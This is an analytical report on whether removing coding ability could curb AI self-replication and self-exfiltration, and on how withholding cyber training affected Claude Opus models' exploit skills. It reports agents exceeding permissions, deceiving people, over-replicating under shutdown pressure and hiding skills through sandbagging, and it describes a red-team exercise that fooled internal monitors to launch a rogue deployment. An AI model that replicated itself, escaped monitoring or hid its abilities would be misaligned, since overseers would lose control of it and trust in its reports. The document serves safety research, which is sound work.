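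Zhang and colleagues tried to observe whether models are inclined to replicate during ordinary work. They asked 21 models to keep a service responsive as demand rose, without mentioning replication, and ran ten trials for each model. Adding copies was a sensible response, so they counted how often an agent made more than it needed. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both added copies in every trial, but Qwen always made too many and Claude never did. A model's success at replicating is therefore weak evidence of whether it will replicate recklessly.

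Forbidding the use of cluster resources reduced copying by OpenAI's o4-mini from 90% of trials to 20% and stopped it completely in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study's text describes the Claude models in general as having stopped, but its table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial.

When the researchers added that failure would lead to a shutdown, o4-mini's rate rose from 20% to 30%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier report from the same Shanghai laboratory, interprets this as a sign that an agent under "survival pressure" is more willing to break constraints. But each condition had ten trials, so the rise reflects a difference of one trial.

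The effect was clearer in another scenario, in which an automatic process kept removing copies of the agent's service. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in 90% of trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved its service to a new deployment, outside the one being cut back, in 70%. But the instructions had made uninterrupted service the agent's "primary mission", so the models may have copied themselves more to complete the task than to survive. Many models also copied themselves without solving the problem. Qwen3-32B, using step-by-step reasoning, added copies every time but moved its service only once in ten trials. The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), again found models that made copies without responding correctly.

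### Agents inside a developer's own systems

An agent that works for an AI developer may not have to move anything, because the developer already has the weights, the hardware and the software that runs the model. The agent would still have to start extra agents without permission and keep people from noticing or stopping them.

METR examined this risk in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. METR defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation,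 or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The agents' strengths and weaknesses help explain that conclusion. They could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an opponent, so these weaknesses held them back rather than a lack of coding skill. A developer that uses agents as engineers could also hardly remove that skill without losing their engineering work.

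METR found no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, but it did find that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. An agent that starts extra copies of itself might therefore be doing so just to get more computing power for its assignment.

One of METR's researchers also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing a malicious Claude trying to launch a rogue deployment undetected, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught the plan almost immediately if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to carry out such a plan undetected, because they work through difficult problems in written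 reasoning that a monitor can read. That protection depends on models continuing to reason in writing, not on whether they can write code.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If a coding restriction makes some stages harder without blocking them, its value depends on how many times an agent can try. In the following example, the numbers are invented, and success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at another.

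Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of the five stages. Its chance of passing all of them is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If a restriction cuts the chance of passing three of the stages to 60%, the overall chance falls to 0.9² × 0.6³, or about 17.5%. That is a large reduction for one attempt, but an agent that makes ten attempts would still succeed at least once about 85% of the time, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.825¹⁰, or about 15%.

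| Invented case | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| All five stages at 90% | 59% | Nearly 100% |
| Three stages cut to 60% | 17% | 85% |
| One stage cut to 1%, the others at 90% | 0.7% | 6% |

Blocking one stage almost completely does far more to prevent self-exfiltration and replication than making three stages harder, and the blocked stage doesn't have to involve code. For example, a network rule that stops nearly all large uploads could block the transfer of the weights.

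Even a low measured success rate can matter if agents can easily try many times. Opus 4 succeeded in only two of its 36 runs, but at that rate ten independent runs would produce at least one working copy about 44% of the time. A company that runs thousands of agents gives them many more than ten opportunities. Real attempts are not independent, however. If an agent fails because it lacks a necessary skill, it may fail the same way all ten times, and the 44% figure would then be too high. The figure could also be too low, because an agent can repeat only the stage that failed instead of starting again.

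Detection limits the number of attempts. In the same invented example, suppose the agent can keep trying, but half of its failures lead to a permanent shutdown. The restricted agent then eventually succeeds about 30% of the time, compared with 74% for the unrestricted one. The coding restriction helps much more here than when the agent has ten attempts without risk of shutdown, because each failure is another chance to catch it.

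## Can coding ability be removed while general reasoning stays?

A training-level restriction is useful only if the model loses its coding skill, doesn't regain it, and keeps most of its other abilities. Researchers have reduced small models' scores on a programming test to zero while leaving everyday reasoning mostly intact, though the models got worse at mathematics. But when a developer removes a skill after training, a modest amount of further training usually restores it. A model takes much longer to acquire a skill it never learned, although the experiments that show this mostly covered subjects such as medicine and biology, and none covered programming as a whole.

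### Switching off the neurons that matter for code

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove coding ability directly. They chose coding because it is a powerful skill with plenty of good data and little risk in a research setting. Their method, selective pruning, works on neurons, the small units inside a model that respond more or less strongly to each piece of text. It has four steps:

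1. Run the model on samples of code and of other text, and record each neuron's average activity on both.
2. Divide each neuron's activity on code by its activity on other text to get a score.
3. Switch off the 2% of neurons with the highest scores.
4. Measure how well the model now predicts both kinds of text, then score the remaining neurons again and repeat.

Written as a formula, the score of a neuron *n* is

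score(*n*) = *I*(code, *n*) / (*I*(text, *n*) + ε)

where *I* is the neuron's average activity, ignoring its sign, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6, so it goes early. One that averages 0.9 on both scores about 1 and stays longer, even though it is more active on code. The repeated scoring matters because other neurons sometimes take over the work of those that have gone.

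In the largest OPT model tested, which has 6.7 billion parameters, cutting accuracy at predicting code by about 80% also cut accuracy on other text by about 20%. The other text was the Pile, a large general collection, with most of its code filtered out. A smaller cut of 35% on code lowered accuracy on other text by 5%. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word, had doubled on other text by the time it had risen 64-fold on code.

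The table shows, for each of four models, the largest gap between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on other text. A larger gap means that coding ability was separated more cleanly from performance on other text. Feed-forward neurons process each position in the text separately, while attention neurons combine information from different positions.

| Model | Gap when pruning feed-forward neurons | Gap when pruning attention neurons |
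|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Coding ability was hardest to separate from general reasoning in Pythia, and generally harder to separate in smaller models than in larger ones. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that Pythia did worst because it was the only one of these models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. They had expected dropout to make separation harder, since it might encourage a model to spread each skill across many neurons. The models also differ in other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

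Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text. This suggests that it may be difficult to prune one kind of programming, such as writing exploits, and leave the rest.

The experiment provides little evidence about reasoning because it only measured how well the models predicted text, and a model can predict most words in an encyclopedia article without being able to solve a problem. The results also don't show whether pruning removed an understanding of programming or just the ability to handle text laid out like code.

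### Smaller cuts in newer models

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, also tested reasoning. They worked with individual weights instead of whole neurons, and estimated how much each weight mattered for predicting code and for predicting Wikipedia articles. They set the top 0.5% for code to zero, except any that were also in the top 0.5% for Wikipedia. As a control, they removed the same number of weights of similar size from the same parts of the model.

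The table gives scores in percent. HumanEval contains 164 short Python problems, GSM8K contains school math word problems, and HellaSwag contains descriptions of everyday situations for which the model must pick a sensible continuation.

| Model | Weights removed | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 |
| | Coding weights | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 |
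| | Control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 |
| | Coding weights | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 |
| | Control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
| | Coding weights | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 |
| | Control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 |

Removing the coding weights eliminated coding ability in all three models and left everyday reasoning mostly intact, but it also damaged mathematics. Kum and colleagues call the weights they found "code-biased rather than code-exclusive", and the degree of bias varied widely between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the removal lowered the mathematics score by 63.5 points, compared with 7 for the control. In the other two models, the drop was only 7 or 8 points larger than the control's. A lighter setting still halved Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score while leaving it able to solve 29% of the programming problems, so a more cautious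 cut would not have avoided the damage.

A model that scores zero on HumanEval may still know something about programming. A program with one misplaced bracket fails the test, so a model that had lost only the ability to write correct syntax could score zero. It might still be able to explain a program or spot a flaw in one, and those abilities matter for cyber misuse.

Some skills are harder to isolate than others. *SCALPEL* (2026) removed 24 language skills, one at a time, from a model with a billion parameters. Removing translation lowered the translation score from 82.5% to 57.5% and left the model's general perplexity unchanged at about 11. Removing language generation lowered the generation score by a similar amount but raised perplexity to about 51. According to the paper, this is because generating text depends on parts of the model that many skills share. Programming also involves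 generating long, structured text, so it may be closer to language generation than to translation.

Targeting a narrower ability than coding might do less damage to general reasoning. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes training a model to do badly on questions about offensive cybersecurity while still answering questions about ordinary computing. The model's scores on the offensive questions fell sharply, with little effect on its general knowledge. But the questions were multiple choice, so they tested whether the model could recognise a correct answer about an attack, not whether it could write a working exploit.

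### Keeping a skill out from the start

Pruning has to separate skills that a model has already combined. A developer can instead leave the relevant text out of the training data, which researchers call data filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this on medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous subjects that their models were too small to learn properly. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases from them.

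Removing words and phrases worked much better than removing whole documents. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document removal. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology and no worse at subjects further from medicine. The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on larger models.

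Code would be harder to filter out of training data than medicine. It appears in forum answers, lecture notes and scientific papers, and someone has to decide how much of that counts as code. Filters also misclassify text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites an earlier filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and it removed more than 8% of the training data.

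Shilov and colleagues tested a method that handles such mistakes better. It builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which proposed controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. They reserved a small set of neurons for biology, let articles labelled as biology change only those neurons, and deleted them after training. Biology text that the labels had missed also tended to change the reserved neurons, because they already responded to the subject. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at the same level of general performance. Learning everything else took about 5% more computing power.

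*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this for code. Its method, GRAM, adds a removable module to the network for each sensitive subject. An 800-million-parameter model had four modules, for virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module had about the same effect as training a separate model without that subject, and the rest of the model did nearly as well as one trained normally. All mainstream programming languages stayed in the permanent part of the network, so the experiment shows that a developer can remove one unusual language, but not that a developer can remove programming ability as a whole.

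Modules would let a developer give different users different capabilities. The developer could switch the cybersecurity module on for verified defenders and off for everyone else, and ordinary users could not talk the model into using a skill it lacks. GRAM produces all these versions in a single training run, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each.

The results also have limits. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could complete tasks, and their largest model had 5 billion parameters. They did not test how the method interacts with the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They warn that if an unwanted skill overlaps heavily with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. The overlap with other skills is probably larger for programming as a whole than for a narrow target such as the cyber training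 that Anthropic withheld from Claude Opus 5.

### Does reasoning depend on code in the training data?

Several studies suggest that a model trained without code would also reason less well. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on both text and code beat a text-only model of the same size on most reasoning tasks. It also beat a text-only model with 13 billion parameters. Most of the tasks did not involve programming. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites other work that found similar gains across many tasks, model sizes and designs.

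*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) points out that one experiment removed code without controlling for the total amount of training data. This makes it weaker evidence, because the model may have done worse simply because it trained on less data.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, ran a larger and more careful test, and its results suggested the opposite. They built a training collection of about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and separated "pure code" (standalone programs without comments or explanations) from material that mixes code with ordinary language, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. Earlier studies had often combined the two. They then trained models with and without the pure code, keeping the mixed material in both. When they removed the pure code, they added more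 of everything else to keep the total the same.

When trained without pure code, the models got much worse at programming, as expected, but better at difficult mathematics. Including pure code lowered mathematics scores by 14.4% on average. Scores fell most on hard problems, by 47.2% on OlympiadBench, which uses competition problems, and by 22.6% on the MATH benchmark. Including it raised scores on the easier GSM8K by 0.4% and lowered scores on two tests of everyday reasoning by a little over 2%.

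Part of the explanation is that the models without code had more room in their training for mathematics and other text. The result is still useful here, because a developer that dropped code would have the same room to fill. Zhao and colleagues think the earlier studies found benefits because their "code" included a lot of mixed material, and that worked explanations help reasoning more than programs do. For example, Aryabumi and colleagues found that a training mix with about 25% code worked best, but they counted web-page markup as code.

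So standalone programs seem unnecessary for reasoning, at least in models like these. But models also learn some programming from the mixed material. A developer that keeps this material will get a model that can still write some code, while removing it may take away explanations that help with reasoning. Zhao and colleagues did not remove both kinds of material together, so their experiment doesn't show how much reasoning ability would remain without either.

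Smaller studies show that the effect of code depends on the task. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine training mixes containing 25% to 45% code. As the share of code rose, models with a billion parameters did worse on HellaSwag (correlation −0.94) but somewhat better on a test of social reasoning (0.51). The study did not test mixes with little or no code.

In *How code helps different tasks?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six finished models a little extra training on 1,706 Python examples. Average question-answering scores rose in all six, by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, and mathematics scores rose in four. In Qwen3-4B, mathematics rose by 1.4 points while programming fell by 6.5, and in Gemma-2-9B mathematics fell by 3.0 points while programming rose by 0.5. These changes are small, and Yu and colleagues did not test them for statistical significance, but they suggest that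 changing a single model doesn't always move its mathematical and programming skills in the same direction.

### Why good programmers are usually good reasoners

Models that are better at coding also tend to be better at general reasoning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. For benchmarks in different categories, the median was 0.68, not much lower than the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models and found that one general factor accounted for 75% of the variation in their scores on ten benchmarks.

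Not every analysis finds a single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The correlation between comprehension and reasoning was only 0.51. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a possible second one, which separates models good at agentic tasks from those better at vision and mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mostly to the choice of models and benchmarks.

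Whichever analysis is right, these correlations can't show whether a model could lose its coding skill and keep its reasoning. Models differ in size, computing power, data quality and age, and each of these affects both skills, so the two can rise together even if neither depends on the other. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. To learn whether one skill depends on the other, researchers have to change one inside a model and measure the effect on the other, as the pruning experiments did.

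A weak correlation wouldn't prove that the skills are separable, either. Models could rank differently on two skills that rely on the same part of a network, because each skill also needs something the other doesn't.

Coding may also depend on reasoning more than reasoning depends on coding. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) examined one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that its score on a set of short Python problems drew on several reasoning abilities. This doesn't show that those abilities depend on programming. If the dependence is mostly one-way, a developer could more easily remove coding ability without damaging reasoning, but the model would keep much of what it needs to learn programming again. Zhao and colleagues found that adding mathematics to the training data raised scores on competitive programming problems from the website Codeforces by 37%, so even data without any code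 can improve a model's programming.

### Skills that are hidden but still there

A model can do badly on a test even if it has the skill being tested. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studies this using models trained to show certain abilities only when a prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. These models look weak to evaluators who don't know the password. The paper measures how much of the hidden ability evaluators can recover without it.

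A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover a hidden skill fully. Training on one hidden skill could also bring back others, including some locked with a different password. This helps evaluators, who may not know exactly what to look for, but it also means that teaching a model something harmless might restore a skill its developer meant to suppress. The method was less reliable without good demonstrations, which evaluators won't have for a model that programs better than anyone who could provide them.

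Newer methods recover hidden skills in more cases. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) covers eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and models with hidden coding ability. Reference-grafting closed 99% and 94% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores in two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% in Gemma-2-9B. An evaluator who relied on it alone would have badly underestimated Gemma-2-9B.

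Results can vary widely by method, even within one family of models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on Mistral models that hid their ability in two ways. The table shows the accuracy that three of these methods reached on the base version.

| Method | Password-locked model | Model with disrupted internal activity |
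|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no further training | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Ordinary further training of all weights | 28.2% | 58.4% |
| The study's own method | 52.3% | 57.1% |

An evaluator who used only further training would have underestimated the password-locked model, and one who used only examples would have underestimated the other model. Results also varied between trials. The standard deviation was about 17 points over five trials of further training on the password-locked model, so a single trial could easily have missed most of its ability.

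Researchers hid these skills on purpose, whereas a developer would be trying to remove coding ability. But if the removal only suppresses the skill, the model would look the same on an ordinary test as one that had lost it.

### How quickly removed skills return

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a trained model. The usual way to check whether it worked is to retrain the model on the removed subject and measure how quickly it catches up with a model that never lost that knowledge. If it catches up quickly, it probably still had most of the knowledge.

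Shilov and colleagues ran this check on their Wikipedia models. They compared their own method and two filters with RMU, one of the strongest unlearning techniques. The light filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

| How biology was removed | Training steps until it returned | Biology text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
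| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Light filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| Reserved neurons, then deleted | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology text, or 3.7% of its 3.7 billion tokens. All four models recovered, but the model that had unlearned biology needed only roughly a tenth of that amount, while the strictly filtered model needed about two-thirds. Unlearning seems to have left more of the knowledge in place than strict filtering did.

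Unlearning also proved fragile in other experiments. In tests by Roland and colleagues, further training on only about half a million tokens undid most of the effect of another unlearning method. For the largest models that Rathi and Radford tested, recovering medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after their word-by-word filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after filtering whole documents. The filtering method can therefore matter as much as the decision to filter. The largest filtered model in these studies had 6.9 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports safeguards that resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of further training.

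The pruning studies can't be added to this comparison because they don't show whether a model would learn to program again after its coding weights were removed. Pochinkov and Schoots did not retrain their models, because of the cost. Kum and colleagues removed the coding weights only after the models had been compressed or given further training. They found that weights identified in the original model were still the right ones to remove in nearly all of 21 cases, which would save a developer from searching again after each update.

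Training data for relearning to code is easy to find, since public websites hold huge amounts of code. Who can retrain the model matters more. Customers who access it over a network usually can't change its weights freely, but anyone who has stolen the weights or has an open-weight model can. An agent that had copied its own weights to a machine it controlled might also be able to change them, so removing coding ability is least dependable after self-exfiltration.

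Some ability may come back without retraining. Shilov and colleagues expect that a person could supply missing knowledge in the prompt, as others have shown with filtered models. An agent with a browser could do this itself by looking up manuals and examples. Knowledge of a programming language's rules is probably easier to replace this way than skill at finding mistakes in a long program, though none of these studies measured the difference.

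### What a low score proves

A high score on a coding test shows that a model has at least that much ability, but a low score does not prove that the ability is missing. It may be hidden, or the model may have failed because of a superficial problem such as broken syntax. The evaluators may also have used weak software around the model, which can lower scores a great deal. GPT-3.5's score on programming problems roughly doubled in an early experiment that let it revise its work.

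Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a suppressed coding skill is still present. Their method finds such a skill 60% of the time, and a model without the skill always scores low. These numbers are invented. If the model scores low, the chance that the skill is still there is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

The test has lowered the chance that the skill remains to 29%, which is still far too high to claim that the skill is gone. If a second method with the same success rate also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 14% if the two methods' failures are unrelated, but stays at 29% if they fail on exactly the same models. Evaluators therefore learn more from two methods that work differently than from repeating one, and the opposite results on the two Mistral models show why.

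A developer can better support a more limited claim, such as "The model did not regain this skill within 300 million tokens of further training," which others can check and try to disprove. The developer can report which methods it tried, how much retraining the model received, and how the model's progress compared with that of a model that had never learned to program. None of the tests in these studies could support the broader claim that the model cannot write code.

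## What happened when a developer withheld cyber training but kept coding?

Researchers have mostly tested the removal of skills on small models. In 2026 Anthropic tried a milder measure on its commercial models. It tried to limit the cyber ability of Claude Opus 4.7 during training, then avoided training the next two Opus models on cyber tasks. All three models still improved at coding. The last of them, Opus 5, came very close to Claude Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but was clearly behind at turning those flaws into working exploits.

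### Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after limiting access to Mythos Preview. It had promised to test new cyber safeguards on less capable models first, and Opus 4.7 was the first such model. Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", that is, to reduce the model's cyber skills more than its other skills. Several methods fit that description, including filtering the training data, dropping security exercises, and unlearning.

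Opus 4.7 still improved at programming. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 with coding, visual reasoning improvements* (2026) reports that it scored 64.3% on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, nearly 10% higher than Opus 4.6. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* lists the cyber results from the model's system card, the report that Anthropic publishes with each release.

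| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, partial exploits | 22.8% | 45.2% | not given |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Cybench is a set of security exercises. In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the model gets a general description of a known weakness in real software and tries to reproduce it. In the Firefox test, the model tries to turn browser crashes into exploits.

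The Cybench scores are not very informative because all three models were near the maximum. On CyberGym, Opus 4.7 did not improve even though its programming did, as we would expect if the effort had succeeded. But its rate of partial exploits in Firefox roughly doubled. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives a lower figure for Opus 4.7, which achieved at least partial success in 35.2% of attempts. That is still well above the rate for Opus 4.6.

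To judge the effort properly, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way except for that effort. Opus 4.6 is a poor substitute because it differs in other ways too, and a new model can fail to improve at something for many reasons.

### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Opus 5 on 24 July. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that Anthropic "intentionally avoided training" both models on cyber tasks. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 uses slightly weaker wording, stating that Anthropic "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on them.

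Anthropic withheld practice at cyber tasks, but neither phrase means that it removed what the models knew about security. The models learned from large amounts of public internet text, which includes a great deal about software flaws, and their training made them better at debugging. Withholding practice is a much smaller restriction than the data filtering or pruning that researchers have tested.

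Cyber scores began to rise again with Opus 4.8. It scored 78.8% on CyberGym, up from 73.1% for Opus 4.7, and its rate of full Firefox exploits rose from 1.2% to 8.8%. On a third test, OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic judged the two models roughly equal, although Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest grade on three targets and Opus 4.8 reached it on none.

Opus 5 improved much more, in both programming and cyber tasks. It more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on the coding benchmark Frontier-Bench. On another, CursorBench, it came within 0.5% of the best score of Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its tests at this point because the best models were scoring too close to the maximum.

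### Four tests of three models

The table compares Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests, so the scores show what the models can do and not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The last column shows how much of the distance between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 Opus 5 covered:

share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
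|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, full code execution | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

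OSS-Fuzz is named after a Google project that keeps feeding unusual inputs to open-source programs to see whether they crash. Anthropic's test uses about 830 of the project's entry points, the places where the inputs go in, from 228 pieces of software. The model gets a fully patched program and no hint about where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 for a crash that involves misuse of memory, more as it gains control over what the program writes and where, and 1.0 if it can redirect the program's sequence of instructions. The table's first row counts any score above zero, and the second counts only scores of 1.0.

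The Firefox test starts later in an attack. Opus 4.6 had already found the crashes, in a version of the browser that Mozilla has since fixed. The model receives 50 categories of crash, works out which crashes are useful, and tries to write an exploit that copies a secret into another folder. It gets five attempts per category, or 250 in all. The test includes Firefox's engine for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, but not the browser's sandbox or other layers of defence. A real attacker would also have to get past those.

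ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model gets both the faulty version and the patch that fixes it, which give a good indication of where the flaw is, but several of V8's defences stay on. Sixteen "flags" mark its progress from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code, which is the result in the table. Each model had 410 runs. In half of them, the test software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early, which raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 flags to 10.14.

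CyScenarioBench, developed by the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with many stages that depend on one another. The simulated networks include monitoring that responds to the attack and employees, some more careful about security than others. Anthropic used nine of the benchmark's challenges, which Irregular keeps private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

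A fifth test, ExploitGym, measures whether models can exploit 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and Linux. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each attempt was limited to two hours. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz points out that it fell behind when the limit was six hours, so a short test could make the two models look more alike than they are. Another weakness of ExploitGym is that each model judges whether its own exploits used the intended flaw.

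### Why finding flaws improved more than exploiting them

In the Firefox test, Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 218 of its 250 attempts, almost as many as the 225 for Mythos 5. Of the attempts that made progress, Mythos 5 turned 98% into full exploits, compared with 60% for Opus 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8. So Opus 5 had also improved a great deal at this later step without practice at cyber tasks, but it still trailed Mythos 5.

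Finding a vulnerability is close to ordinary programming, because a programmer reviewing code also looks for places where it might mishandle an input. In one example from Anthropic, Opus 5 traced a bug in a popular package manager to its root cause and fixed an unusual case that the community's patch had missed. Any training that improves this kind of work probably also improves the search for vulnerabilities. Tests of Mythos Preview by the security firm XBOW are consistent with this. The Decoder reported that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code.

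Writing an exploit requires making a broken program do something specific despite defences designed to prevent it. Programmers rarely do that in ordinary work, so general training probably offers less practice at it.

The exploit counts are less reliable than they look. The models split the 17 complete exploits in OSS-Fuzz 4 to 13, but two equally good models would split them at least that unevenly about 5% of the time by chance. The Firefox percentages may depend on very few bugs, because a model can score very well on this test by mastering just two. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Mythos Preview's system card, that model's rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4% when Anthropic removed the two bugs the model exploited most.

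An attacker can also try again. If each Firefox attempt were independent, Opus 5 would have an 89% chance of at least one full exploit in three attempts, about the same as Mythos 5 has in one. As with replication, real attempts are not independent, so repetition would probably help less than this. The gap between the models matters most for flaws that Opus 5 can't exploit at all, and success rates across attempts don't show how many such flaws there are.

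Opus 5's weakness at writing exploits hinders unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. Someone who can't write exploits gets less help from Opus 5 than from Mythos 5, but a skilled attacker could take a flaw that Opus 5 has found and write the exploit by hand.

### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

Anthropic described Opus 5 as "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities. But AISI tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and concluded that it performed "similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview". In each attempt, the agent could use up to 100 million tokens and had to exploit a chain of weaknesses on different machines to reach a goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment.

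| Simulated network | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a company network | Finished 8 of 10 attempts | Comparable | Comparable |
| Doing Life: a company network with basic defences | Not finished; best attempt reached step 22 of 23 | Not finished; best attempt reached step 21 | Not finished; best attempt reached step 21 |
| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | Not finished; 3 of 5 flags in the best attempts | Not finished | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |

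Opus 5 went further on Doing Life than any earlier model, but it was less consistent in the later stages and completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On Cooling Tower, it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview. AISI judged that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them.

These results probably differ from Anthropic's because the tests require different skills. AISI's networks contain weaknesses common in real ones, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An agent can make a lot of progress by recognising these weaknesses and exploiting them in the right order. It has much less need to find a flaw in fully patched software and write a complete exploit for it, the task on which Opus 5 was furthest behind Mythos 5.

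That explanation doesn't account for Opus 5 falling well behind on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long attacks on networks. Part of the reason may be that CyScenarioBench's defensive monitoring responds to attacks, while AISI's networks only recorded detections. The Decoder reported that AISI is building harder tests with active defences, which could help show whether they explain the difference.

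The UK AI Security Institute's tests may also be too small to reveal a moderate difference. A model that finishes eight of ten attempts could have a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. Results can also change between rounds. Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower when the institute first tested it, but it later became the only model to do so.

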